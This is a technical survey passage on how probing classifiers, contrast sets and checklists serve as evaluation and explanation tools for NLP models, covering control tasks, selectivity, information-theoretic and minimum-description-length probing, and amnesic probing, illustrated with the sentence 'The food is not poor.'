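# Probing Classifiers, Contrast Sets and Checklists as Explanation and as Evaluation in NLP

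## What test accuracy hides and what an explanation is asked to supply

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, sort and write text. Most of these systems now use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and researchers have mostly judged them by the share of test questions they answer correctly. Probing classifiers, contrast sets and checklists are tools for finding what that score leaves out. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a model. A contrast set is a test item plus versions of it that an expert has slightly edited, mostly in ways that change the right answer. A checklist is a collection of simple tests, each for one ability, such as handling negation. Probes for language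 date from about 2015. Contrast sets and the best-known checklist method, CheckList, both appeared in the spring of 2020.

Over the same years, another literature developed on explainability, the attempt to present how a model works in terms people can understand. It shares methods and some authors with the testing literature, and researchers disagree on whether a probe or a contrast set explains a model or only tests it. The disagreement depends on technical details, which are easiest to see using one task and one example sentence.

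### A sentence about food

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a writer's attitude to something is positive or negative. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used the sentence "The food is not poor." as a test in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced CheckList, and accepted either positive or neutral as the right answer.

The simplest sentiment classifiers count words. Developers give the program texts that people have labelled, and it estimates how often each word appears under each label. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, work through an example with five miniature film reviews as training data. For the new text "predictable with no fun", the program multiplies the frequency of each label by the estimated probability of each word under that label. It gets 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so it correctly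 labels the text negative. But the calculation doesn't connect "no" with "fun". "Predictable" and "no" had appeared only in negative reviews, and there were more negative reviews than positive ones. Together these outweighed "fun", which counted as praise.

The same method would probably label "The food is not poor." as negative, since "not" and "poor" are both likely to be more common in bad reviews. Jurafsky and Martin note that one usual remedy is to mark every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that the "like" in "didn't like" becomes a different word with its own statistics. Even when the classifier is wrong, anyone can see why it gave an answer by looking at the table of probabilities and redoing the sum.

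### Layers and hidden states

Current language models offer no such table. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Every layer then revises these lists in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a series of additions: each block reads the current list and adds its own output to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one token at layer ℓ in a single line:

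$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, or representation, which is the list of numbers the model has computed for that token by the end of layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, the list for "poor" is the same in "The food is poor." and "The food is not poor.", apart from information about position. After the first attention block the lists can differ, because the block can add information from "not". Whether it does, and whether later layers use that information, depends on what the model learned in training.

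After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a model that writes text, the possible outputs are the tokens in its vocabulary, and each probability is the chance that a token comes next. To make a sentiment classifier, developers typically replace that matrix with a small one that gives a score for each label, then train the model further on labelled reviews. Developers made sentiment classifiers this way from BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), two language models used in much of the research on these tools.

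The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token per layer, so the six tokens of "The food is not poor." (the full stop counts as one) produce about 55,000 unlabelled numbers. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) contrasts this with a decision tree, where every branching point is a rule a person can read. In a neural network, it is far from clear what one unit or layer represents or contributes to the answer. This is what researchers mean when they call a model opaque, or a black box.

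### What the score measures

To measure held-out accuracy, researchers collect texts, have annotators give each one a label (the gold label, which counts as correct) and set part of the collection aside. The model trains on the rest. Its held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside items on which its answer matches the gold label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{items where the model's label equals the gold label}}{\text{all held-out items}}$$

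The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested for CheckList scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews.

Testing on held-out items can expose a model that has merely memorised its training data, but not one that relies on accidental patterns running through the whole collection. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a well-known archive of internet newsgroups. It reached 94% held-out accuracy. They then applied LIME, their method for estimating which words weigh most in a single prediction, and found that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The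 held-out posts came from the same archive, so these words helped the classifier there too, but they would be useless almost anywhere else. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, argue that datasets have systematic gaps, meaning kinds of possible example that are missing from the collection. Some gaps are annotation artifacts, patterns that annotators accidentally create when writing examples. Because of these gaps, a simple rule can fit the data. A random split leaves the same gaps in the test set, so the rule scores well there too.

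An average score can also hide failures even when the data has no gaps. If a construction occurs in 2% of the test items, a model that gets every one of them wrong can still score 98%. Breaking the score down by topic can still hide such failures. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT scored 91.5% on these and RoBERTa 93.9%, so the two look nearly equal. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested them on made-up sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed on 84.8% of these and RoBERTa on 7.2%. Both had trained on film reviews, so the change of subject from films to flights cannot by itself explain the difference. The likelier reason is that real sentences containing "not" usually also contain other words that indicate the correct label.

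Well-chosen test sentences also have a limit, because a model can label them correctly without processing the words that matter. In the lecture slides *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, Aaron Mueller (2026) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that is just a short list of keywords. It labels a sentence positive if it finds "great", "good" or "love", negative if it finds "bad", "worst" or "hate", and positive by default. It is right about "The movie was great." and "I hated it." It is also right about "The food is not poor.", but only because that sentence contains no listed keyword and gets the default label. The classifier has processed neither the negation nor the adjective. "The food is poor." would expose the fault, but a tester would have to think of trying it. Gardner and colleagues accept the same limit for contrast sets, which can show that a model goes wrong near a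 given example but can never confirm that it goes right.

### What counts as an explanation

If correct answers do not reveal how a model reached them, the next step is to ask for an explanation. But researchers have no agreed technical definition of explainability. Lyu and colleagues start from a common one, the extent to which a model's internal mechanics "can be presented in understandable terms to a human", and note that authors differ on what the mechanics are and who the human is. Some writers also distinguish explainability from interpretability, while others do not. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and seven used the two words interchangeably.

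There is more agreement on how to sort explanations. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example why a classifier called "The food is not poor." negative. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour in general, for example by showing that it gives "not" no weight anywhere. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers, 46 of which offer local explanations. Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc explanation, such as one from LIME, takes extra work after the model has answered. The word-counting classifier needs no post hoc explanation because the calculation that produces its answer is already readable. The most common form of local explanation in NLP is feature attribution, which scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

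Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a system highlights random sensible-looking words whenever the model is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, but the highlighting would not show how the model reached its predictions. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend.

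This leads them to some strict rules for judging faithfulness. People's opinions of an explanation are not evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels are not evidence either. A faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test that rewards explanations for pointing at the correct answer measures what people think the model should have done. Held-out accuracy is only a comparison with gold labels. Contrast sets also need gold labels, and CheckList needs at least a person's expectation of how the answer should behave. These tools can still be used to build explanations, since the rule only covers how to check them. But it does mean that a high or low score alone does not explain how the model reached its answers.

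Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who check whether explanations are faithful rely on a few assumptions they seldom state. Some assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Others assume that one model must reason in the same way when it makes the same prediction on two similar inputs, so its explanations should match too. Those who use attribution scores tend to assume that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently, so they can test the scores by deleting the top-scoring words and seeing whether the output changes. The sentence "The food is not poor" shows how fragile the assumption of independence is. "Not" should push towards praise before "poor" but towards complaint before "good", so it has no independent contribution to measure.

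They conclude that strict faithfulness is out of reach. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. This seems right, and it is also the only standard that the tools described here could meet.

### Common aims

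The approaches put different questions to the example sentence:

- **Probe:** can a small classifier tell from the model's hidden state for "poor" that the word is negated?
- **Contrast set:** does the model label both this sentence and close edits of it, such as "The food is poor.", correctly?
- **Checklist test:** how often does the model go wrong on a large batch of sentences built to the same pattern?
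- **Explanation:** what led the model to give this sentence the label it gave?

The different questions arise from much the same worries. One is that models are opaque. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this as a main motivation for probing, and the surveys of explainable NLP open with it as well. Another is that models may rely on shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets because simple decision rules can pass ordinary tests, and Lyu and colleagues put the discovery of such artifacts first among their reasons for wanting explanations. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, want specialists to be able to judge whether a model makes "the right predictions for the right reasons". This worry has persisted as models have improved. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in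 Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026, still begins with the question of whether strong performance reflects a grasp of language or reliance on surface patterns.

Practitioners also want to know what to fix. In the CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues complain that a single aggregate score makes it hard to see where a model fails and how to repair it. Four years earlier, the LIME paper had recommended explanations for a similar reason, since it was clear how to repair the classifier once the header words were discovered. Several of the specialists interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues said they used explanations for debugging, but more of them mentioned winning the trust of users and clients. That aim has little counterpart in work on probes or contrast sets. Eleven of the 15 said the explanation methods they had were not good enough for their purposes.

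Explanation and evaluation share aims, which has blurred the line between the two labels. According to Belinkov, the researchers who first probed word representations wanted "more nuanced evaluations" of them, but surveys of explanation methods now include probing. Three of CheckList's four authors had earlier written the LIME paper. The CheckList paper, published in 2020, lists explanations, with LIME as the example, among existing approaches to evaluation, and later counts lack of interpretability among the problems that CheckList cannot directly address.

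Suppose a model labels "The food is not poor." as negative. A developer can count this as an error, but whether it also shows why the model erred depends on what else the researchers measured and how they got from the measurement to a claim about the model. Readers therefore have to ask whether any result from a probe, a contrast set or a checklist explains the model, evaluates it, or does both.

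## Reading parts of speech from a model's hidden states

Probing uses a model's hidden states rather than its answers. Researchers usually try out the method on parts of speech, which have also been the subject of much of the debate about what probes show.

### How a probe works

Belinkov gives a notation for the set-up. A model $f$ has learned some task of its own, such as translating or predicting the next word. Its hidden states for an input $x$ at layer $l$ are $f_l(x)$. The probe is a classifier $g$ that maps those states to a property $z$. An experiment has four steps:

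1. Freeze $f$, so that nothing in the experiment changes it.
2. Run text through $f$ for which annotators have already marked $z$, and save the states $f_l(x)$.
3. Train $g$ to predict $z$ from most of the saved states.
4. Report how often $g$ is right on the rest.

The result is the held-out accuracy of the probe $g$, not of the model $f$. It depends on $g$ and the probing data, as well as on $f$ and its training data.

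Take "The food is not poor." again. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection behind many of these experiments, has 45 tags, and its scheme makes "food" a singular noun, "not" an adverb and "poor" an adjective. The sentence therefore supplies six pairs of a hidden state and a tag, counting the full stop. The simplest probe is linear:

$$g(h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of one word, $A$ has a row of weights for each tag, and $b$ has one extra number for each tag. Suppose there were only three tags, and the state for "poor" produced scores of 1 for adjective, 0 for noun and −1 for verb. Softmax would turn these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the probe would predict "adjective". Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ over many thousands of such words. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or two layers of adjustable units between the state and the scores,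 so it can learn curved boundaries between the tags, while a linear probe can learn only flat ones.

### From grading embeddings to claims about knowledge

The first probes worked on word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) proposed probes as a better way to evaluate embeddings. Köhn compared six embedding methods in seven languages by training linear classifiers to predict part of speech, tense, case, gender and other properties. For comparison, Köhn gave a baseline score from always guessing the most common class and an approximate upper limit from giving each word its own most frequent class. One popular method reached 94.4% on part of speech. Köhn concluded from such high scores that the words of a class mostly lie together in one region of the embedding space, because a linear classifier assigns each class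 a single convex region (one without dents or gaps).

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to predict facts about countries and cities from the embeddings of their names. For yes-or-no facts about countries, such as membership of the World Bank, their classifier was right 90% of the time, against 86% for always guessing the more common answer. It also predicted telephone calling codes well. An embedding that only indicated a country's region would have been enough for this, because codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa and those beginning with 3 or 4 to Europe. Predictions of the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order, were worse than the baseline. A probe could therefore succeed at predicting a property because the embedding contained something correlated with it.

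Later papers moved from embeddings to the hidden states of whole models and drew stronger conclusions from the scores. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) used part-of-speech probes to judge how good a translation model's representations were for learning word structure. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) treated the probe's performance as a proxy for the quality of the translation model itself on the probed task. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) states that beating the most-common-class baseline "entails" that the representations contain non-trivial information about morphology. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) presents linear probe scores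 as evidence about "linguistic knowledge".

The boldest wording is in the title of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), which refers to the steps, starting with part-of-speech tagging, that older language systems ran one after another. But the paper warns that failing to find a pattern does not prove its absence, and that finding one does not reveal how the model uses it. Belinkov observes that researchers described good probe scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms. Some researchers also took a low score to mean that the property was missing.

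### Random labels as a control

By 2019, part-of-speech probes were scoring around 97%, but it was unclear how much of that score reflected linguistic structure encoded in the model's hidden states and how much came from the probe itself learning to tag words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving the same probe a task that the model could not have learned.

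A control task keeps the text, the hidden states and the 45 tags, but replaces the correct tags with random ones. For each word type $v$, meaning a distinct word such as "poor" however often it occurs, a random draw picks a tag $C(v)$. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag in every sentence. "Poor" might become a past-tense verb throughout and "food" a number. The draws follow the real frequencies of the tags, so common tags stay common. No language model could have picked up these assignments from text, because they did not exist until the experiment. To get them right, a probe has to work out from the state which word it is looking at and then recall the tag for that word. It can only guess at words missing from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

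$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

They ran this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built on a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. ELMo has a bottom layer of context-free word embeddings and two layers above it that mix in context. The table below shows the results for the first of these two upper layers. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by a tenth from the gaps between the rounded scores in the table.

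| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on real tags, but on random tags the probe with a hidden layer scores more than 21 points higher than the linear probe. ELMo's states have 1,024 numbers each, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the single-layer MLP has more than a million. That capacity lets the MLP memorise arbitrary tags and get 92.8% of them right, which is not evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. A researcher who reported only the 97.3% accuracy on real tags could not tell how much of it also came from memorisation.

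Selectivity doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model's hidden states. It measures what the probe is capable of memorising, and the real tags may still be easy to read from the states even if the probe could have memorised them. Nor is the single-layer MLP's selectivity of 4.5 the part of its accuracy due to ELMo, since selectivity compares scores on two different tasks. A low figure means that accuracy alone is poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not fix low selectivity. Dropout switches off random units during training, and with a moderate amount of it, the MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

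Hewitt and Liang also probed a recurrent network with random weights that took ELMo's trained word embeddings as input. An MLP probe reached 97.1% accuracy on real tags from this network's output and 97.0% from ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy therefore showed no benefit from training the recurrent layers, but selectivity was higher for ELMo, at 8.8 against 1.6 with MLP probes and 31.4 against 20.6 with linear probes. Hewitt and Liang conclude that word identity is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that does well there must be relying on something the model learned.

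That is a reasonable inference, but high selectivity does not show that the layer being probed learned the property. The random network had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe. Its word embeddings were trained and presumably already group nouns with nouns, but the layers above them had learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, a reading that needs this qualification.

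Choosing a probe is harder for more difficult properties. In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. A bilinear probe, the nearest thing to a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The single-layer MLP got 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random version of the task. Hewitt and Liang think the hidden states contain some information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe can't extract, and accept that researchers may sometimes want the MLP. On this task, raw accuracy did reveal the effect of training. The bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the random network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer, presumably because knowing a word rarely tells you what its parent is.

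*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method removes the separate classifier and prompts the language model itself to produce the tag. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. Under the usual interpretation, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The model's hidden states contain word identity, so the model can help solve the control task even though it was never trained on the random labels.

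*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the part-of-speech version of the method almost unchanged. Belinkov had noted that giving each word a random label suits properties of words, but that it was less clear how to extend this control to other properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends it to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers transplant them into another run. A control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take, which is not always word identity. Here, states from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.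 All 50 of the main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat the shuffled control.

### Is there anything to find that the sentence lacks?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole distinction between reading a property from the states and learning the task. They start by asking what it would mean for a state to contain information about a tag. Let $T$ be the tag and $R$ the hidden state. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

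$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an estimate. If the probe assigns probability $q(t \mid r)$ to the correct tag, its average loss, $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$, equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus a penalty for every way in which $q$ departs from the true probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so the probe always understates the information:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

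A better probe has a smaller penalty and gives a closer estimate. If probing measures mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, because handicapping it for selectivity makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning words partly depends on memory.

Their other argument goes deeper. The data processing inequality is a theorem which holds that no computation on a piece of data can add information about something else. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$, so

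$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;f(S))$$

Suppose that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same states. This is a mild assumption, because the states are long lists of finely graded numbers. One could then, in principle, compute the sentence from the states, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two quantities must be equal. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence alone, and no experiment is needed to show this. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, and even of a sentence in cipher.

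Pimentel and colleagues trained large probes on a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages and compared them with probes on fastText, a set of context-free word embeddings. For English, fastText reduced the uncertainty about a word's tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so context removed a further 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of the 11 languages. In theory it could never do worse, since its states determine which word is present, but with limited training data fastText was easier for the probes to learn from. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because few words are ambiguous enough to need context.

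The theorem is correct, and it refutes any claim that probes discover *how much* information a model's states contain, but it does not invalidate probing altogether.

Hewitt and Liang had already noted that a powerful enough probe, given enough training data, could learn any task from states that preserve the sentence. Two sets of such states can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the property. Pimentel and colleagues grant that other researchers may have had this in mind all along, and they urge the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

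### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed such a measure a few weeks earlier. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a text, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If she uses no knowledge of the states, each of $n$ words costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of tags. With 45 tags that is about 5.5 bits a word. If both have a probe that gives probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct tag $y_i$ given the state $x_i$, a standard result of information theory lets her send all the tags in

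$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A tag to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one at 0.5 costs a whole bit.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to cover that as well. One solution, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly. Before training, the two agree on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights. Training gives Alice a distribution $\beta$ over the weights $\theta$ that work well, and the total becomes

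$$L^{\text{var}} = KL(\beta \parallel \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}[L_\theta]$$

The first term measures how much $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$. It is small if the probe needs only a few weights, set roughly, and grows if it needs many weights set precisely. The second term is the average over $\beta$ of $L_\theta$, the number of bits needed to encode the tags when the probe has weights $\theta$.

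The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of tags at the full price, both parties train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. With blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} L_j$$

Here $L_j$ is the number of bits needed to encode block $j$ with a probe trained on all the blocks before it. The total is lower if the probe learns quickly. In an invented example, Alice has 1,000 tags to send and uses 549 bits for the first 100. With one set of states, the probe learns quickly and gives each of the next 400 correct tags a probability of 0.5, so they take 400 bits. With another, it learns slowly and gives each a probability of only 0.05, so they take 1,729 bits. Both probes give each of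 the last 500 correct tags a probability of 0.9, so these take 76 bits in either case. The totals are 1,025 and 2,354 bits, even though the probes' final accuracy could be identical.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with the two-layer MLP that had done so badly on selectivity. Code lengths are in kilobits, for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
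|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. The variational code, which removes unneeded units as it trains, also kept a larger probe for the random tags. On the first layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and of 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also steadier than accuracy across probe settings. On the bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, whereas code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

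Researchers have not yet settled which layer of ELMo best represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is higher for the second layer, but code length is shorter for the first. A layer scores better on selectivity if word identity is hard to recover from it, whereas this does not shorten the code for the real tags. Accuracy is little help because the layers differ by a fraction of a point, and Voita and Titov found that changing the random seed could reverse their order. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest that a gap of about half a point may not be a real difference, in which case collecting more data would not help.

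Description length answers the information-theoretic objection because two sets of states can hold the same information and still need codes of very different lengths. But the length also depends on the kind of probe and how it learns, so it shows how easily that kind of classifier can extract the property, not whether the rest of the model can extract it as easily.

### What random networks can do

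Many researchers took linear probes to be the safe choice, on the grounds that a linear probe is too simple to work out the property by itself. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that this is not enough. Let $f_{\text{rand}}$ be a network with random weights and $z$ a property that varies smoothly enough with the input. Under standard conditions on the network, for any error $\epsilon$ above zero there is a width beyond which, with high probability, some linear readout $W$ satisfies

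$$\mathbb{E}_x \| W f_{\text{rand}}(x) - z(x) \|^2 \leq \epsilon$$

A wide random network computes many different curved functions of its input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

In a simulation where the property was a point's position in a square, a width of about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover the position from a random network as well as from a trained one. The networks differed when Kutluozen and colleagues instead predicted the features from the position. At a width of 1,024, position accounted for 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in a random network. The pretrained models they tested were all vision models. These had more structure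 than random networks, but the tested factors were far from dominating their features.

The evidence on real networks therefore does not come from language, but language researchers had already found the same effect in Hewitt and Liang's random network, and Voita and Titov measured it on a larger corpus. When they replaced ELMo's weights above the bottom layer with random ones, an MLP probe still reached 95.7% accuracy on part of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer and 91.3% for the bottom layer. The online code lengths were 294, 192 and 462 kilobits, respectively. Randomly mixing in neighbouring words therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent benefit of ELMo's context layers, and a probing study that omits this baseline will overestimate the effect of training.

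*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) runs roughly the reverse test on language models, using an equation fitted to predict a model's hidden state at the full stop from the sentence's subject, verb and object. The equation accounted for more than 60% of the variation in that state in three models, including Qwen3-8B, and linear probes derived from it performed about as well as ordinary trained ones. However, the sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the chef" and differed only in those three words, so the words were bound to determine the state. The finding is that their contributions are largely additive.

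### Grammaticality in open-weight models

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe with better safeguards to test whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error, but a model may well give it a higher probability than a correct sentence about something unusual, so a sentence's probability is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical.

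Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. They did this for six open-weight models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the probe on collections of linguists' examples with subtler errors, such as faulty agreement. The probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's probabilities did. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, the probabilities did better, so the probe had not simply learned to detect odd sentences.

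The same English-trained probe also worked on other languages. The score is the chance that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored 0.83 for Swedish and 0.67 for Chinese, while the model's probabilities scored 0.66 and 0.58. On the smallest Llama model, the Chinese scores were only 0.57 for the probe and 0.55 for the probabilities. On closely matched Dutch pairs, the probabilities did better than the probe in all four models tested.

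The probe's transfer from English to Chinese is better evidence about the models than a high score on familiar data would be. A probe trained only on English cannot have memorised anything about Chinese words, so its success on Chinese must come from how the model represents the two languages. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the model's probabilities, so it is unclear whether the model uses this distinction to predict words.

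## Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

Like the grammaticality probe, every ordinary probe leaves open whether the model uses the property the probe finds. As Belinkov points out, the model's own task plays no part in training the probe, so the probe would get the same score even if the rest of the model ignored the property.

A model *encodes* a property if a probe can read it from the hidden states, and *uses* the property if changing it in those states changes the model's output. For instance, a sentiment classifier's hidden state for "poor" may well mark the word as an adjective, while the label the classifier gives "The food is not poor." depends only on what the words mean.

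### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a chosen property was useless and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a model choose between the labels. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of MultiNLI.

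Probe accuracy was almost the same after either kind of training. In a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, a probe predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on the control dataset and 82.9% when it had been trained ordinarily (chance is 50%). Across four types of model and three properties, the two scores always differed by less than three points. The probes could not have memorised the relevant words, because the words that carried the property in their test data did not occur in their training data.

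Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the same network's tense score on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But that was above chance, and models trained on the control datasets still scored about the same as the others.

They then tried an artificial task for which pretraining could not have supplied any information. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and a premise implied a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a separate classifier still predicted from its hidden states, with 90.3% accuracy, whether a string contained a c.

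Training on data where a property is constant doesn't push a model to learn the property or to discard it, so it is not very surprising that the model still encoded tense. These results show that a model doesn't necessarily need a property just because a probe can detect it. They don't show whether a model trained on all of MultiNLI uses tense.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property. They removed the property from BERT's hidden states and measured how the model's word predictions changed.

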